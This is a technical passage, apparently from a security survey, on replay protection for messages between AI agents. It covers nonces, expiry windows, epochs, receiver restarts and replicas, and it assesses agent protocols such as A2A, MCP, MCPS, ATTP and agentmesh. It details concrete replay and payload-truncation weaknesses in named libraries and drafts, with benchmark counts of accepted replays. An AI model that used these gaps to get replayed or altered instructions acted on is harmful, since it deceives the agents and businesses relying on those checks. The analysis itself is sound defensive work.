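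Spacecraft operators have good reason to want overlapping checks, because an attacker may be able to tamper with the onboard clock. *Authenticated encryption for space telemetry* (2026) combines a rising counter with a two-second time window. If the clock goes wrong, the ground station may reject genuine data. The operators can then rely on the counter alone until the clocks agree again. The counter still stops repeated messages during that time, but the ground station can't check a message's age.

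### Whether a single counter would be enough

If B only needs to stop repeats, a strict counter is enough, provided that before acting on a message, B saves its number in storage that survives a crash. Once B has accepted message 41, the stored number never falls below 41, so B will always reject a copy of that message.

This takes 8 bytes per sender and needs no clock. The proof is also shorter, because B never has to forget anything. *ZK-ACE* relies on the same property. Its stored counter rises with each transaction, so an attacker cannot reuse an old number, provided that the database stores the counter correctly. The counter has 64 bits, which would last about 58 million years at 10,000 messages a second. If it runs out, the system refuses further transactions, so no number is repeated.

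In return for the savings, B loses any message that a later one overtakes. B could instead accept only the next number in sequence, as the IETF's DTLS 1.3 does for the messages that set up a connection. A DTLS receiver discards any message with a lower number than the one it expects. It may either hold messages with higher numbers until the gap closes, which takes memory, or drop them, which forces the sender to resend them.

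An adversary on the network can exploit both versions. If B accepts any higher number, the adversary can deliver message 42 first, and B will then reject 41. If B accepts only the next number, the adversary can withhold 41, and B stops acting on anything A sends. With random nonces, withholding one message affects only that message.

B needs more than one counter if A sends messages in parallel. Liskov and colleagues use timestamps as their rising numbers, so their receiver also refuses messages that arrive out of order. A sender with several unrelated messages in transit at once must therefore give each its own connection identifier, although it can reuse the identifiers later. The number of counters depends on how many messages are in transit at once, not on how many A has ever sent. If A has 50 workers that each send one message at a time, B needs 50 counters, which take up only 400 bytes,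 but A has to assign the identifiers and make sure that two workers never share one.

*OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for infrastructure that registers agents and helps them find one another, warns against preventing replay with some other number that the messages already contain. It has separate fields for identifying a request, ordering events and preventing replay, because these fields behave differently when a sender tries again. For example, a retried request keeps its identifier but normally gets a new nonce, so a receiver that treated the identifier as a replay counter would refuse honest retries.

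Delayed delivery is the more serious gap. If the adversary withholds message 41 and lets 42 through, 41 becomes useless, so a busy sender gets some protection. But if 41 is the last refund A signs on Friday, the adversary can deliver it on Monday and B will pay. The adversary can also hold back everything A sends for a week and then deliver it in order.

A counter with an expiry time stops repeats, keeps messages in order and limits delay, and it uses very little memory. It is probably better than the full rule with random nonces for an agent that runs as a single process and whose instructions, such as changes to a refund limit, must take effect in sequence.

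### When a nonce and an expiry time are enough

Many agents have parallel workers and no strict message order to preserve. For them, random nonces with expiry times are usually enough. Several recent designs, including Lan and colleagues' payment verifier and *aiAuthZ*, combine a store of used nonces with a time limit and have no epoch.

*Agent Transfer Protocol* (2026) does the same for messages that agents send through mail-like servers. A receiver accepts timestamps up to 300 seconds old or 60 seconds ahead, and remembers each pair of sender and nonce from that window. By the retention rule given earlier, it may need to keep a nonce for 360 seconds.

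The protocol also has an inbox that keeps messages after delivery, so an agent can be offline for longer than five minutes without losing its messages, as long as its server is running. But the time limit covers only delivery to the inbox. If the agent reads a refund request two days later, it has to decide for itself whether the request is still current.

The nonce and expiry checks are enough for B if its nonces survive restarts, its messages expire within minutes, and the shop can tolerate a wrong message staying payable until it expires. Whether the shop can tolerate that depends on the amounts at stake. A fault that produces thirty wrong refunds of $90 could cost the shop $2,700 before the messages expire, and an agent that trades shares could lose far more in five minutes.

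If messages stay valid for days so that they can wait in a queue, B should check an epoch as well.

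## When the receiver's memory is trimmed, lost or rolled back

The proof that B never accepts a message twice assumed that B never loses nonces through a full memory, a crash or a restored backup, but all three happen in practice. Afterwards, if B finds no record of a message's nonce, it cannot tell whether the message is new or the record was lost. B may pay a refund twice if it accepts the message, or turn away a legitimate refund request if it refuses.

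### When the nonce memory is full

Suppose B has room for 4,096 nonces from A and still needs all of them when another message arrives. The easiest approach to program is to delete an old nonce and carry on. Docs.rs' *ldp-protocol 0.2.0*, a library for the LLM Delegate Protocol (LDP), which language-model agents use to delegate tasks to one another, does this in its replay check. It keeps all senders' nonces in one cache and discards the least recently used nonce when the cache is full. One of the library's own tests fills a two-nonce cache, sends a third message, and then resends the first. The test passes only if the library accepts the resent message.

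LDP's time window limits these replays but does not prevent them. The library refuses a message whose timestamp differs from its clock by more than the window, in either direction. Under the retention rule given earlier, the 60-second window in the tests requires the library to remember nonces for 120 seconds. A cache that holds 4,096 nonces is therefore safe only while all senders together stay below about 34 messages a second, and a hostile sender can exceed that rate on purpose. The library also skips the time check if it cannot read the timestamp. An adversary cannot damage a signed timestamp, but if a sender's software wrote dates in the wrong format, its messages would never expire, and anyone could replay them once the cache had dropped their nonces.

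*Agent Transfer Protocol* instead has the receiving server keep every nonce for as long as it is needed. If the store is full, the server returns a temporary error, and the sending server retries after one second, then two, then four, doubling the wait each time. No replay gets through, but legitimate messages can expire while they wait. Suppose the store has 4,096 places, needs each nonce for 300 seconds, and starts to receive 100 messages a second. It is full after 41 seconds, and the first places come free at 300 seconds. A message refused at 41 seconds is retried for the last time 255 seconds later, at 296 seconds, and then expires. If the load continues, the server can accept only 4,096 messages every 300 seconds, or 13.7 of the 100 that arrive each second, and the rest expire. If all senders share the store, a single hostile sender can keep it full and lock out the others.

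*Agent Transfer Protocol* reports a test of this retry schedule in which the receiving server refused connections. No messages expired in a 240-second outage. In 270-second outages, three or four of the roughly 58 messages in each run expired, all of them sent in the first 15 seconds.

Ghosh's receiver keeps one time for each sender, called the floor. When it discards a nonce to make room, it raises the floor to the timestamp of the message that carried the nonce. It then rejects every message from that sender with a timestamp at or below the floor, so a replay of that message always fails. Liskov and colleagues' general limit works the same way, except that all connections share it.

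With the default memory of 4,096 nonces per sender and a 300-second window, the floor starts to rise when a sender exceeds about 13.7 messages a second (4,096 / 300). At 100 messages a second, the memory covers only about the last 41 seconds (4,096 / 100). B still accepts messages that arrive promptly, but it refuses any that take over 41 seconds longer than the others, despite the 300-second window.

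| Policy | Copy of a forgotten message | Honest messages refused at 100 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Forget the nonce (LDP) | Accepted while its timestamp is in the window | None |
| Return a temporary error (*Agent Transfer Protocol*) | Refused, because the store forgets nothing early | About 86 a second in the long run |
| Forget the nonce and raise a floor (Ghosh) | Refused by the floor | Those delayed about 41 seconds longer than the rest |

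The floor depends on which nonce the receiver discards. Suppose the receiver can store two nonces, and messages with timestamps 10, 5 and 12 arrive in that order. Ghosh's receiver discards the nonce that arrived first, so the floor becomes 10 and a new message stamped 7 is rejected. If it discarded the nonce with the earliest timestamp instead, the floor would be 5 and it would accept that message. Both rules prevent replay. Ghosh chooses order of arrival so that independent receivers make the same decisions, although this rejects slightly more legitimate messages.

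A timestamp far in the future does more harm. Suppose the service that signs A's messages stamps one of them 290 seconds ahead by mistake. At 100 messages a second, B discards that message's nonce 41 seconds later and raises the floor to its timestamp, which is then 249 seconds ahead of B's clock. B refuses everything from A for about the next four minutes. A tighter limit on future timestamps reduces this risk.

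A also learns less from a refusal at the floor than from a refusal for a repeated nonce. In *Agent Transfer Protocol*, a sending server that lost the reply to its last attempt treats "nonce replayed" as proof of delivery. A refusal at the floor doesn't show whether B accepted the message earlier, so A has to find out some other way whether B paid.

Most receivers are better off with a larger memory. Storing 100 nonces a second for 360 seconds takes 36,000 entries, or about 4 MB at 120 bytes each. A small device can save space with a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a nonce it has recorded but sometimes reports a new one as already seen. *Replay-Protected Authenticated Encryption for CAN FD with Ascon-AEAD128 and Flash-Persisted Freshness* (Krishnamoorthy and Nandha, 2026) cites a simulation with 100,000 nonces in which such a filter wrongly rejected 0.166% of the genuine ones.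 B still needs a rule for when its memory fills up, and a separate floor for each sender is probably the best one, because B can keep working through a burst and a hostile sender raises only its own floor.

### Restarting with an empty memory

If B keeps its nonces only in working memory, a crash erases them. B still has its epoch numbers, because it saves each increase to disk, but these do not stop replays while A stays in the same epoch. A copy of the refund message would pass every check until it expired. An adversary who can crash B, perhaps by overloading it, can choose when B loses its nonces.

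Ghosh's algorithm deals with restarts by means of a value called "started", the time at which the receiver created its current memory. For a message with timestamp t, the receiver does the following:

1. It refuses the message if t differs from its clock by more than 300 seconds, or if t is earlier than "started".
2. It refuses the message if t is at or below the sender's floor.
3. It refuses the message if the nonce is in its memory.
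4. Otherwise it records the nonce together with t. It then deletes nonces that are more than 300 seconds old, and if more than 4,096 remain, it discards the earliest arrivals and raises the floor.

Theorem 11 in Ghosh states that such a receiver accepts each message at most once, even across restarts that begin with an empty memory. The proof has four cases. Two match the earlier proof for B: a copy fails step 3 if its nonce is still in memory, and step 1 if the receiver deleted the nonce for age. The other two cover the floor and the restart:

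- If the receiver discarded the nonce for lack of room, the floor is at or above t and the copy fails step 2.
- If the receiver restarted, the message was stamped before "started" and the copy fails step 1.

The last case relies on the theorem's explicit assumption that a message's timestamp is not ahead of the receiver's clock when the message first arrives. The algorithm doesn't enforce this, since it accepts timestamps up to 300 seconds ahead. Suppose A's clock is 20 seconds fast.

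| B's clock | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | B accepts a refund with t = 12:00:20 |
| 12:00:10 | B restarts with an empty memory and sets "started" to 12:00:10 |
| 12:00:11 | A copy arrives. Its timestamp is later than "started" and only nine seconds ahead of B's clock, so B pays again |

Ghosh's general assumption about clocks allows them to differ by 20 seconds, so this could happen in a system that meets every other condition of the theorem.

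B can close the gap by refusing a little more. Let S be the time of the restart. B accepted every earlier message at some time a before S, and it never accepts a timestamp more than δ ahead of its clock. Therefore

t ≤ a + δ < S + δ.

If B refuses every message stamped before S + δ, it refuses every message it could have accepted before the restart. With δ = 30 seconds, B refuses timestamps before 12:00:40, so it rejects the copy. Ghosh's receiver accepts timestamps up to 300 seconds ahead, so it would have to use 300 seconds as δ. *Agent Transfer Protocol* allows 60 seconds, so its receiver would need to refuse only messages stamped before S + 60 seconds.

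Under this rule, a sender with an accurate clock has to wait 30 seconds before B accepts anything new from it, and a sender whose clock is 30 seconds slow has to wait a minute. B also refuses every queued message that A signed before the crash.

According to Ghosh, the sender of a refused message "simply asks again". That is safe for a question but not for a refund, which B may have paid just before the crash. Before asking again, A has to check whether the refund was paid, for example by looking up order 17 at the bank.

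The rule also relies on B's clock staying accurate through the restart. If the clock comes back two minutes slow, S is two minutes too early, and messages that B accepted just before the crash pass again once the clock reaches their timestamps. B can detect the error if it saves its latest clock reading to disk, which it should do anyway.

### Other ways to restart

B can avoid most of this by writing each nonce to disk before it acts on the message. An agent that makes payments can easily write to disk once per payment. The other remedies are for receivers that cannot write that often, or that have lost the disk as well.

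TLS 1.3 lets a returning client send "early data", a request in its first packet, before the server has contributed anything new to the connection. An attacker can copy that packet and send it again, so the server needs its own record of what it has received. The IETF's *RFC 9846*, which replaced RFC 8446 as the TLS 1.3 standard in July 2026, describes a server that records the opening messages it receives within a time window. On the internet, clock errors and delays call for a window of about ten seconds. A freshly started server should reject early data until the window no longer overlaps its startup. A test in Firefox's code, available on Searchfox, has to allow for this wait, because the server rejects early data until at least one window has passed.

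Waiting delays TLS clients very little, because if the server rejects early data, the client completes the ordinary handshake and resends its request one round trip later. B has no such fallback, so it would have to refuse all messages for L + 2δ after a restart. That is six minutes in the running example, whereas the timestamp rule admits new messages after about 30 seconds. If messages were valid for a week, B would have to wait just over a week. Waiting therefore suits short windows, or messages that have no signed issue time.

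An attacker may exploit the TLS fallback by getting one server to process the early data while another rejects it. The client then automatically sends the same request again. According to the IETF, TLS cannot prevent this duplication, so the application has to handle it. A faces the same problem when it signs a new refund after B's restart.

**Asking the sender.** B can also use the clock-free method described earlier and have A sign a random value. OSCORE, a standard that protects messages between small devices even when they pass through intermediaries, has a similar exchange. Krentz and Voigt, in *More Lightweight, yet Stronger*, explain why its ordinary counter was not enough. An attacker could hold back a command to open a door until the owner had walked away, and the lock would still accept it. With the newer "Echo" option, the lock first replies with a value and acts only after the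 owner's device resends the command with a copy of that value. The resent command can therefore be no older than the value.

The exchange works after a restart because no recorded message can contain a value that B has just chosen. B needs only one answer from each sender. A signs the answer after the restart, so if A's clock never runs backwards, every message B accepted earlier has an older timestamp. B can set A's floor to the timestamp of the answer and accept anything newer without waiting for δ to pass. If several workers sign for A, B has to allow for the difference between their clocks.

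Echo adds a round trip, and its guarantee is weaker on slow networks. Krentz and Voigt calculate that with default settings an Echo value must stay valid for at least 51 seconds: two for the value to reach the client, two for processing, 45 for possible resends, and two for the answer to return.

Their alternative, OSCORE-NG, removes the extra round trip by building the sending time into the value used to encrypt each message. To save space, a message normally contains only its position within a time slot of 10.24 seconds. The receiver works out the slot from its own clock and the clock difference it has learned. If an attacker delays the message too long, the receiver arrives at the wrong slot and the message fails authentication. The limit on delay is 7.848 seconds, which is the sum of half a slot (5.12 seconds), half the rounding unit (0.08), an allowance for error in measuring the clock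 difference (2), and the drift possible over the six hours between measurements (0.648).

However, a device that starts a new session has not yet learned the clock difference, so it cannot tell whether the first request is recent. In one of the two set-ups that Krentz and Voigt describe, the device withholds that request from the application until the client has confirmed a random value in a second request. The design was built to avoid such challenges, but it uses one here because the device has no memory to rely on.

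**Saving a limit in advance.** Krishnamoorthy and Nandha protect CAN FD, a network that links the control units in a car, against an attacker who can cut the power to any unit at will. The messages are numbered, and writing every number to flash memory would wear it out. Each receiver therefore saves a limit above all the numbers it has accepted and accepts only numbers below that limit. When it is halfway to the limit, it saves a new one 1,024 higher. If the write is late, the receiver pauses. After a restart, it continues from the saved limit, so it refuses every message it accepted before.

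The receiver also rejects some genuine messages, because the limit may be up to 1,536 above the last number it accepted. At 100 messages a second, that is about 15 seconds of traffic. If the receiver moved the limit in steps of 16, it would lose at most 24 messages, but it would write to flash 64 times as often. On a real CAN FD bus, Krishnamoorthy and Nandha recorded motor torque commands during simulated highway driving and replayed them during braking. An unprotected receiver acted on every replayed command, while the protected one rejected them all and still acted on every genuine command. Krishnamoorthy and Nandha tested power cuts during flash writes only in simulation.

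B can do the same with timestamps. It saves a limit such as 12:01:00, accepts only messages stamped before it, and saves a later limit before its clock reaches the current one. If B restarts at 12:00:10, it refuses everything stamped before 12:01:00, so it rejects new messages for 50 seconds. But B writes to disk only about once a minute, and an error in its clock at restart cannot let an old message through.

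### What happened when Kafka forgot its senders

Apache Kafka, a system that passes streams of records between programs, shows the effects of lost memory when there is no attacker. Each sending program, or producer, has an ID, an epoch and a sequence number that counts its batches of records. The servers, called brokers, remember these values for each producer so they can drop duplicates when a producer resends a batch.

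Brokers delete old records to save space. At first, deleting a producer's last records also deleted the broker's stored state for that producer, so the broker returned an "unknown producer" error for its next batch. The producer then tried to determine whether the error was harmless. If the broker had merely deleted records it had already acknowledged, the producer restarted its sequence numbers from 0 in the same epoch.

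Apache Kafka's *KIP 360 Improve reliability of idempotent transactional producer* describes two ways in which a producer could fail after a broker lost its record of the producer's sequence numbers. If the connection had broken during the previous attempt to send a batch, the producer could not determine whether the broker had stored it. Resending the batch as number 0 might have duplicated it, so the producer had to stop with a fatal error. The second failure could occur when another broker took over after the producer had restarted its numbering. The new broker might still have the old values and expect a higher sequence number, in which case it rejected the new low ones, also causing a fatal error.

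Kafka fixed this in version 2.5.0 by having the producer raise its epoch whenever it restarts its count. A broker with outdated values accepts the new count because the epoch is higher. Brokers also keep their memory of a producer after deleting its records. A producer that groups records into transactions must request the new epoch from a coordinator and include its current one in the request. If another instance of the same producer has already raised the epoch, the coordinator rejects the request, so the outdated instance cannot resume sending.

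The repair left one gap, because a broker with no record of a producer still accepts any batch numbered 0, even if it duplicates one that the broker has since deleted. Kafka's developers tried to add a check, found holes in it, and decided that the other changes made the case unlikely enough. That is reasonable for accidental duplicates, but an adversary with a recording of batch 0 would only have to wait until the broker had no record of the producer and then resend it.

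Raising the epoch is also safe only if the producer knows what happened to its earlier batches. Gustafson's *Idempotent producer may bump epoch and reset sequence numbers prematurely* reports a case in which a broker stores three batches but the connection fails before its replies arrive. If the producer then raises its epoch and sends the same records again, the broker cannot recognise them as repeats. KIP-360 had let producers recover from an error about an expired ID, but Reddy (2024), in *KAFKA-18019*, made that error fatal again because recovery could break the guarantee that Kafka processes each record exactly once. Apache Kafka's *KIP 1228 Add Transaction Version to WriteTxnMarkersRequest* describes a later version of the transaction protocol in which the coordinator always raises the epoch, so that brokers can recognise late or duplicate markers from an old transaction.

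Keeping the memory longer made space a problem again. Kafka now gives every new producer an ID by default, and some applications create large numbers of producers, so Apache Kafka's *KIP 854 Separate configuration for producer ID expiry* gives IDs their own expiry time. Conduktor's *producer.id.expiration.ms* recommends setting this to at least as long as producers keep retrying. The same rule applies to nonces, which a receiver must remember for as long as a copy of the message could still arrive. By default, a broker keeps a record of only the last five batches from each producer, as Apache Kafka's *KIP 1269* explains. Five are enough because a producer, by default, never has more than five requests awaiting a reply. A receiver of agent messages cannot rely on such a limit, because an adversary can send old copies at any time.

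B can adapt Kafka's repair for its own restarts. It adds one to the saved epoch E of every sender, saves the result, and refuses all lower epochs. Any message it accepted before the crash then fails the epoch check if replayed, regardless of clocks. B must send A the new epoch in a signed reply, or an adversary could trick A into jumping to the highest possible epoch. A must also find out which of its earlier refunds B has paid before signing them again. The main disadvantage is that a restart of B forces A into a new epoch at every receiver, which cancels A's messages in transit to C.

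### Restored snapshots

Restoring B from a backup creates a harder problem, because the restored memory looks complete but is out of date. Suppose an administrator saves a snapshot of B at 11:00 and restores it at 12:00, after a disk failure. The restored memory lacks every nonce that B accepted in between. If A moved to epoch 5 at 11:30 to cancel its wrong refunds, B is back at E = 4 and would pay any of those refunds that have not expired.

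Ghosh's restart rule does not help here. "Started" is the time B created its memory, and the snapshot includes that time. If B created its memory at 08:00, it accepts a copy of a refund stamped 11:58, because the refund is recent, later than 08:00 and missing from the restored memory. Theorem 11 does not apply, since it covers only restarts that begin with a new memory. B should therefore set "started" afresh every time its program starts, even if it finds a saved memory on disk.

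B has to refuse every unrecorded message stamped before the restore, even if the snapshot is very recent, just as it would if it had lost its whole memory. Suppose B has lost only the last two seconds. A refund stamped four minutes ago might have arrived late and been paid one second before the failure. B cannot distinguish it from a refund that is arriving now for the first time, so it has to refuse both.

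Some snapshots also capture the running program. When an administrator restores one, B's program carries on from the middle of what it was doing at 11:00 and never goes through a restart. B may notice that its clock has jumped by an hour, but something outside the snapshot should tell it what happened. Each remedy then needs more than it does after a crash:

| Remedy | What it needs after a restored snapshot |
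|---|---|
| Refuse everything stamped before S + δ | A signal that a restore has taken place, and the correct time from outside |
| Wait for L + 2δ | The same signal, and a clock that measures the wait correctly |
| Challenge the sender | The same signal, and random values that B has never used before |
| Continue from a saved limit | A copy of the limit that the snapshot cannot overwrite |
| Require a higher epoch | The highest epoch that B ever accepted, from A or from an outside record |

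If the snapshot includes the state of B's random number generator, B may repeat an earlier challenge after the restore. An adversary who recorded A's answer to that challenge can then replay it, causing B to set A's floor too low. After a restore, B therefore has to collect new randomness before it sends any challenge.

Krishnamoorthy and Nandha do not try to solve this problem. They count a control unit whose flash memory someone has rolled back as compromised. Their saved limits have a check code that detects accidental damage but involves no key, so a forged limit would also pass. A signature on the limit would stop forgery but not rollback, because an old limit with a valid signature is still valid. An administrator or an attacker who restores it is in effect replaying B's own records to B. B therefore needs a number that only rises and that lives somewhere the attacker cannot restore,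 such as a hardware counter or a separate service. (Restoring the sending agent causes a different kind of repetition, in which the agent signs new messages for work it has already done.)

### Replicas with separate memories

Many services run several replicas of the same program. If the replicas have separate memories, each would pay the refund once, just as gateways that keep their own records would. Ghosh rules this out by assumption, requiring all replicas that answer for one identity to share one memory.

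The IETF sets a weaker minimum for early data in TLS, requiring each server to accept a given packet no more than once. That is enough to stop attacks that need thousands of repeats, but a shop with ten server replicas could still pay a refund ten times. Where servers cannot share storage across all locations, the standard's preferred arrangement is to make one storage zone responsible for each client ticket and have the other zones refuse early data for it.

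B can likewise route all of A's messages to one replica, as operators of Ghosh's implementation must do between processes. The replicas then don't need to share memory until the one handling A fails. Its successor has no record of A's messages, so it must treat the takeover as a restart and reject every message stamped before the takeover time plus δ. The old replica must also have stopped, because if it is only cut off from the others, both will accept A's messages.

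Copying nonces to a standby replica lets it take over without rejecting honest messages only if the standby stores each nonce before any replica acts on the message. If the first replica pays before the standby has confirmed the nonce, and then fails, the standby's copy is a fraction of a second out of date, and it has to reject as many messages as a replica with no record of past nonces. Waiting for the standby's confirmation adds a network round trip to each message, and B has to stop accepting messages whenever the replicas cannot reach each other.

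Giving each replica its own name is simpler. A addresses the refund to B1, and B2 rejects any copy because the recipient does not match. But if B1 fails, A must sign a new message to send the refund to B2, and it may not know whether B1 already paid.

*Agent Transfer Protocol* limits the same risk with a rule for senders. When a domain lists several receiving servers, the sending server tries the next one only if it could not establish a connection. Once it may have delivered the request, it does not try another server, so that two servers never accept the same message. An adversary with a copy of the message can ignore this rule, so the receiving servers still need to share their memory.

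## What current agent protocols require, and what tests of them found

Two of the best-known protocols for AI agents have no replay check of their own. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find each other and exchange tasks, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a model to tools and data. Both can run over an encrypted and authenticated connection, but as Ghosh describes them, their messages contain no signed nonce or time that a receiver could check against its records. A2A 1.0 lets an agent's owner sign its Agent Card, a file that describes the agent, but this doesn't help a receiver detect a replayed message because the card is the same for old and new messages.

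Nearly all protocols that protect individual messages, including INK, *aiAuthZ* and *Agent Transfer Protocol*, pair a nonce with a timestamp. None of the nine systems below requires an epoch that only increases.

| System | Nonce | Time limit | Rising epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A 1.0 | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| MCP | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| uAgents, from Fetch.ai | Absent | Absent | Absent |
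| Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) | Absent | Optional | Absent |
| Agent Network Protocol (ANP) | Included | Included | Absent |
| AP2 | Included | Included | Absent |
| MCPS, a proposed addition to MCP | Must | Must | Absent |
| ATTP, a proposed protocol for web requests | Must | Must | Absent |
| agentmesh, a Microsoft library | Included | Included | Absent |

"Must" means that the text explicitly requires the check. "Included" means that the check is part of the system, though its description may not say whether a receiver can skip it. The entries for A2A, MCP, uAgents, ANP and AP2 follow Ghosh's reading of their specifications. The ACP entry draws on *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025), which reports that ACP recommends short-lived access tokens but does not enforce them. uAgents messages have an expiry field, but it only limits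 how long the sender waits for a reply.

### MCPS and its nonce memory

MCPS and ATTP are Internet-Drafts that Raza Sharif submitted in March 2026. Both are proposals, not IETF standards, and these versions expired in September.

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) wraps each MCP message in a signed envelope with a 128-bit random nonce and a timestamp. By default, the receiver rejects messages more than 300 seconds old, and it should allow another 60 seconds for clock differences. It must store each nonce for at least 360 seconds, the sum of the two.

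That minimum is too short if the receiver also accepts timestamps up to 60 seconds ahead. By the retention rule given earlier, a message dated 60 seconds ahead stays acceptable for 420 seconds, so an adversary has a minute to replay it after the receiver deletes the nonce. A receiver can avoid this by following another recommendation in the draft, which is to delete a nonce only when the message's timestamp has become too old. The draft also explicitly rejects only timestamps that are too old. A receiver that applied this rule literally would accept a message dated a week ahead, and would keep accepting it throughout that week.

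The draft specifies that receivers check for replays by looking up the nonce string alone, because anyone can change the signature of an MCPS message into a second valid signature. A receiver that compared whole messages would accept the altered copy as new, even though its nonce is unchanged. Looking up the nonce alone catches the altered copy, but it also lets one sender block another's message by using its nonce first. Storing and checking the nonce together with the sender's identifier would still catch the altered copy and would prevent this blocking.

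The order of the checks also allows a race. The receiver looks up the nonce in step 4, verifies the signature in step 9 and stores the nonce in step 10, but the draft does not require these steps to be atomic. Two workers that follow the steps exactly can therefore both accept the refund on order 17. When the memory is full, the draft lets the receiver drop the least recently used nonce "as a last resort". This conflicts with the requirement to keep nonces for 360 seconds and creates the same gap found in the LDP library. The draft also lets a single-process receiver keep its nonces in working memory, which a restart erases, and has no rule for restarts.

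Revocation is the closest thing MCPS has to an epoch. Each agent has a "passport", a credential that ties its key to its identity. Once a receiver learns that the issuer has revoked A's passport, it refuses everything A signed under it, even recent messages. This would stop the thirty wrong refunds, but A would need a new passport before it could send anything else. Revocation may also come too late, because receivers that use a list of revoked passports refresh it every 300 seconds by default, and most messages would expire in that time anyway. Querying each passport's status is faster. The strictest of the draft's five trust levels requires real-time revocation checks, while the lower levels skip them by default.

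### ATTP and what the signature covers

*ATTP* (Sharif, 2026) requires every web request from an agent to include a timestamp and a nonce of at least 128 bits. Server software checks both before the application receives the request, and the protocol has no unprotected mode.

The description of the signature contradicts itself. According to step 4 of the procedure, the agent creates the nonce and timestamp, and the signature covers both. But the agent has already computed the signature in step 2, and for a request with a body, it signs only the body. A programmer who follows step 2 as written leaves the nonce and timestamp unsigned. An adversary could then repeatedly resend an old refund request with a new nonce and the current time, and the server would pay the refund each time.

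Requests without a body do not have this problem, because the agent signs a string made up of the method, path, nonce and timestamp. Most such requests only read data, so the ambiguity affects the requests that matter most. Signing these four values with the body would remove the ambiguity.

### The agentmesh library

Microsoft's *agentmesh 3.7.0*, a preview library for governing agents, includes code that signs and checks MCP messages using a MAC with a shared secret. The receiver checks the timestamp, then the MAC, and then looks up and records the nonce in a single locked operation. This avoids the race in MCPS and prevents a forged message from using up a nonce.

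Whoever installs the library chooses the timestamp tolerance and how long the library remembers nonces. The code checks only that neither is zero. The retention rule requires nonces to be remembered for at least twice the tolerance, so someone who set both to 60 seconds would give an attacker up to a minute to replay a message.

The library's own tests use 60 and 120 seconds, which looks exactly right but is one second short. The code counts in whole seconds and deletes a nonce when its time is up, while it still accepts a message whose age equals the tolerance:

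| Seconds on the receiver's clock | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The receiver accepts a message dated 60 and keeps the nonce until 120 |
| 120 | The receiver deletes the nonce. The message is exactly 60 seconds old, so a copy passes |
| 121 | The receiver refuses every copy as too old |

The receiver could close this gap by remembering messages for 121 seconds. The gap is small because it requires a sender whose clock is a full minute fast, but an adversary who knows of such a sender can send the copy at exactly the right second.

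The signed message contains a payload, a timestamp and a nonce, but does not name the sender or recipient. If A and B share a secret, an adversary can send A's message back to A, and it will pass A's check because A does not record the nonces of messages it signs. To prevent this, the application has to name both parties in the payload. Senders that use the same nonce store also share its memory, with the weaknesses described earlier. The supplied store is in working memory, so a restart empties it, but a developer can replace it with a permanent one.

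The library also joins the three signed parts with colons and does not check the nonce's format. An adversary can therefore move the start of a payload, up to any colon, into the nonce without changing the string that the MAC covers. The receiver has not seen this nonce before, so it accepts the shortened payload. Shortened structured data will usually fail to parse, but a language model might act on shortened plain text. Accepting only nonces of a fixed length and alphabet would prevent this attack.

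### Fifty replays in the PCM benchmark

Ghosh tested how many false messages a receiver accepts under PCM and under other protocols. The benchmark has 926 messages, of which 712 are false in one of 16 ways. The messages come from real runs of a signing service, in which programs ran test suites, fetched web pages, wrote files and asked people for approval.

One of the 16 classes concerns delivery and consists of 50 replays of five kinds: copies with a nonce the receiver had already accepted, copies sent to a different receiver, copies outside the time window, copies sent after the receiver had restarted, and copies at or below the sender's floor. Ghosh wrote a model of what each protocol lets a receiver check and ran the messages through it.

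| Modelled receiver | Replays accepted, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| A2A, with or without a signed Agent Card | 50 |
| SCITT receipts | 50 |
| uAgents | 40 |
| AP2 | 36 |
| Verifiable Intent | 36 |
| HTTP Message Signatures with a nonce memory and a time window | 20 |
| PCM | 0 |

SCITT is a standard for recording signed statements in a public log. A receipt proves that a statement is in the log, but doesn't show whether the statement has been delivered before. The uAgents model caught only the ten copies sent to a different receiver, because its signed envelope names the recipient.

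HTTP Message Signatures with a nonce memory and a 300-second window, the combination Ghosh attributes to ANP, did best among the existing designs. It rejected all 30 copies with a known nonce, a different receiver or an old timestamp. It accepted all ten copies sent after a restart, because it kept its nonces in working memory, which the restart cleared. It also accepted all ten copies below the floor, because it had no floor. A receiver needs a floor only if it discards nonces early, so these last ten cases don't count against a receiver with enough room for every nonce.

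AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent both check signed permissions for purchases. Thirty of the 50 replays were about test results, web hosts or files, for which no such permission exists, so all thirty passed. Both models rejected 14 of the other 20. That count may overstate their protection against replay, since each also rejected 16 honest messages, half of them for not disclosing values the model needed.

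Combining protocols helped little with the hardest cases, which were copies sent after a restart or below the floor. A receiver that accepted a message only if the AP2, SCITT and HTTP models all accepted it still let through 18 of these 20 copies. None of the three has a rule for a receiver that has lost its stored state.

The comparison favours PCM in some respects. Its author built the models from specifications, without running the protocols' software, and added them after seeing PCM's results. He also added the time-window and floor cases after the first run, and the floor is PCM's remedy. All the runs used one machine, so the sender's and receiver's clocks presumably agreed, and the benchmark probably never tested PCM's restart gap, which appears when the sender's clock is fast. The models' main failures are still credible because they follow from the protocols' designs.

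PCM itself accepted ten of the 712 false messages, and in all ten the message was new but its evidence was out of date. In five, the sender cited a test suite's earlier pass, although the code had since changed and the suite had then failed. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file that it had since overwritten. A nonce and a timestamp show that a message is new and recent, but they do not show how old the facts in it are. Ghosh advises receivers to set a separate age limit for the oldest record that a message cites.

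### The 2025 comparison of agent protocols

Louck and colleagues attacked two running systems: the official implementation of the server for CORAL, a framework in which agents exchange messages through a central server, and their own simulation of ACP. They ran 50 trials on each. They judged A2A from earlier literature.

The CORAL server rejected every replayed message with the error "Transport not found". It accepts a message only if the message names an open connection to the server, and the researchers had sent their copies as separate web requests. The copies therefore failed before any nonce check could have made a difference, and the test does not show whether the server would recognise a copy sent over an open connection. The researchers say CORAL's design also includes nonces, whereas Ghosh groups CORAL with plain A2A, and this test cannot show which description is correct.

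An adversary may also be able to open a connection. In all 50 trials, the server accepted a connection to a session with a valid session identifier and a wrong key. It also accepted connections under the name of an agent that did not belong to the session. Louck and colleagues did not test whether an adversary could use such a connection to get a replay accepted, and left that to future work. Until someone tests this, their "mitigated" rating for CORAL's replay protection covers only adversaries without a connection.

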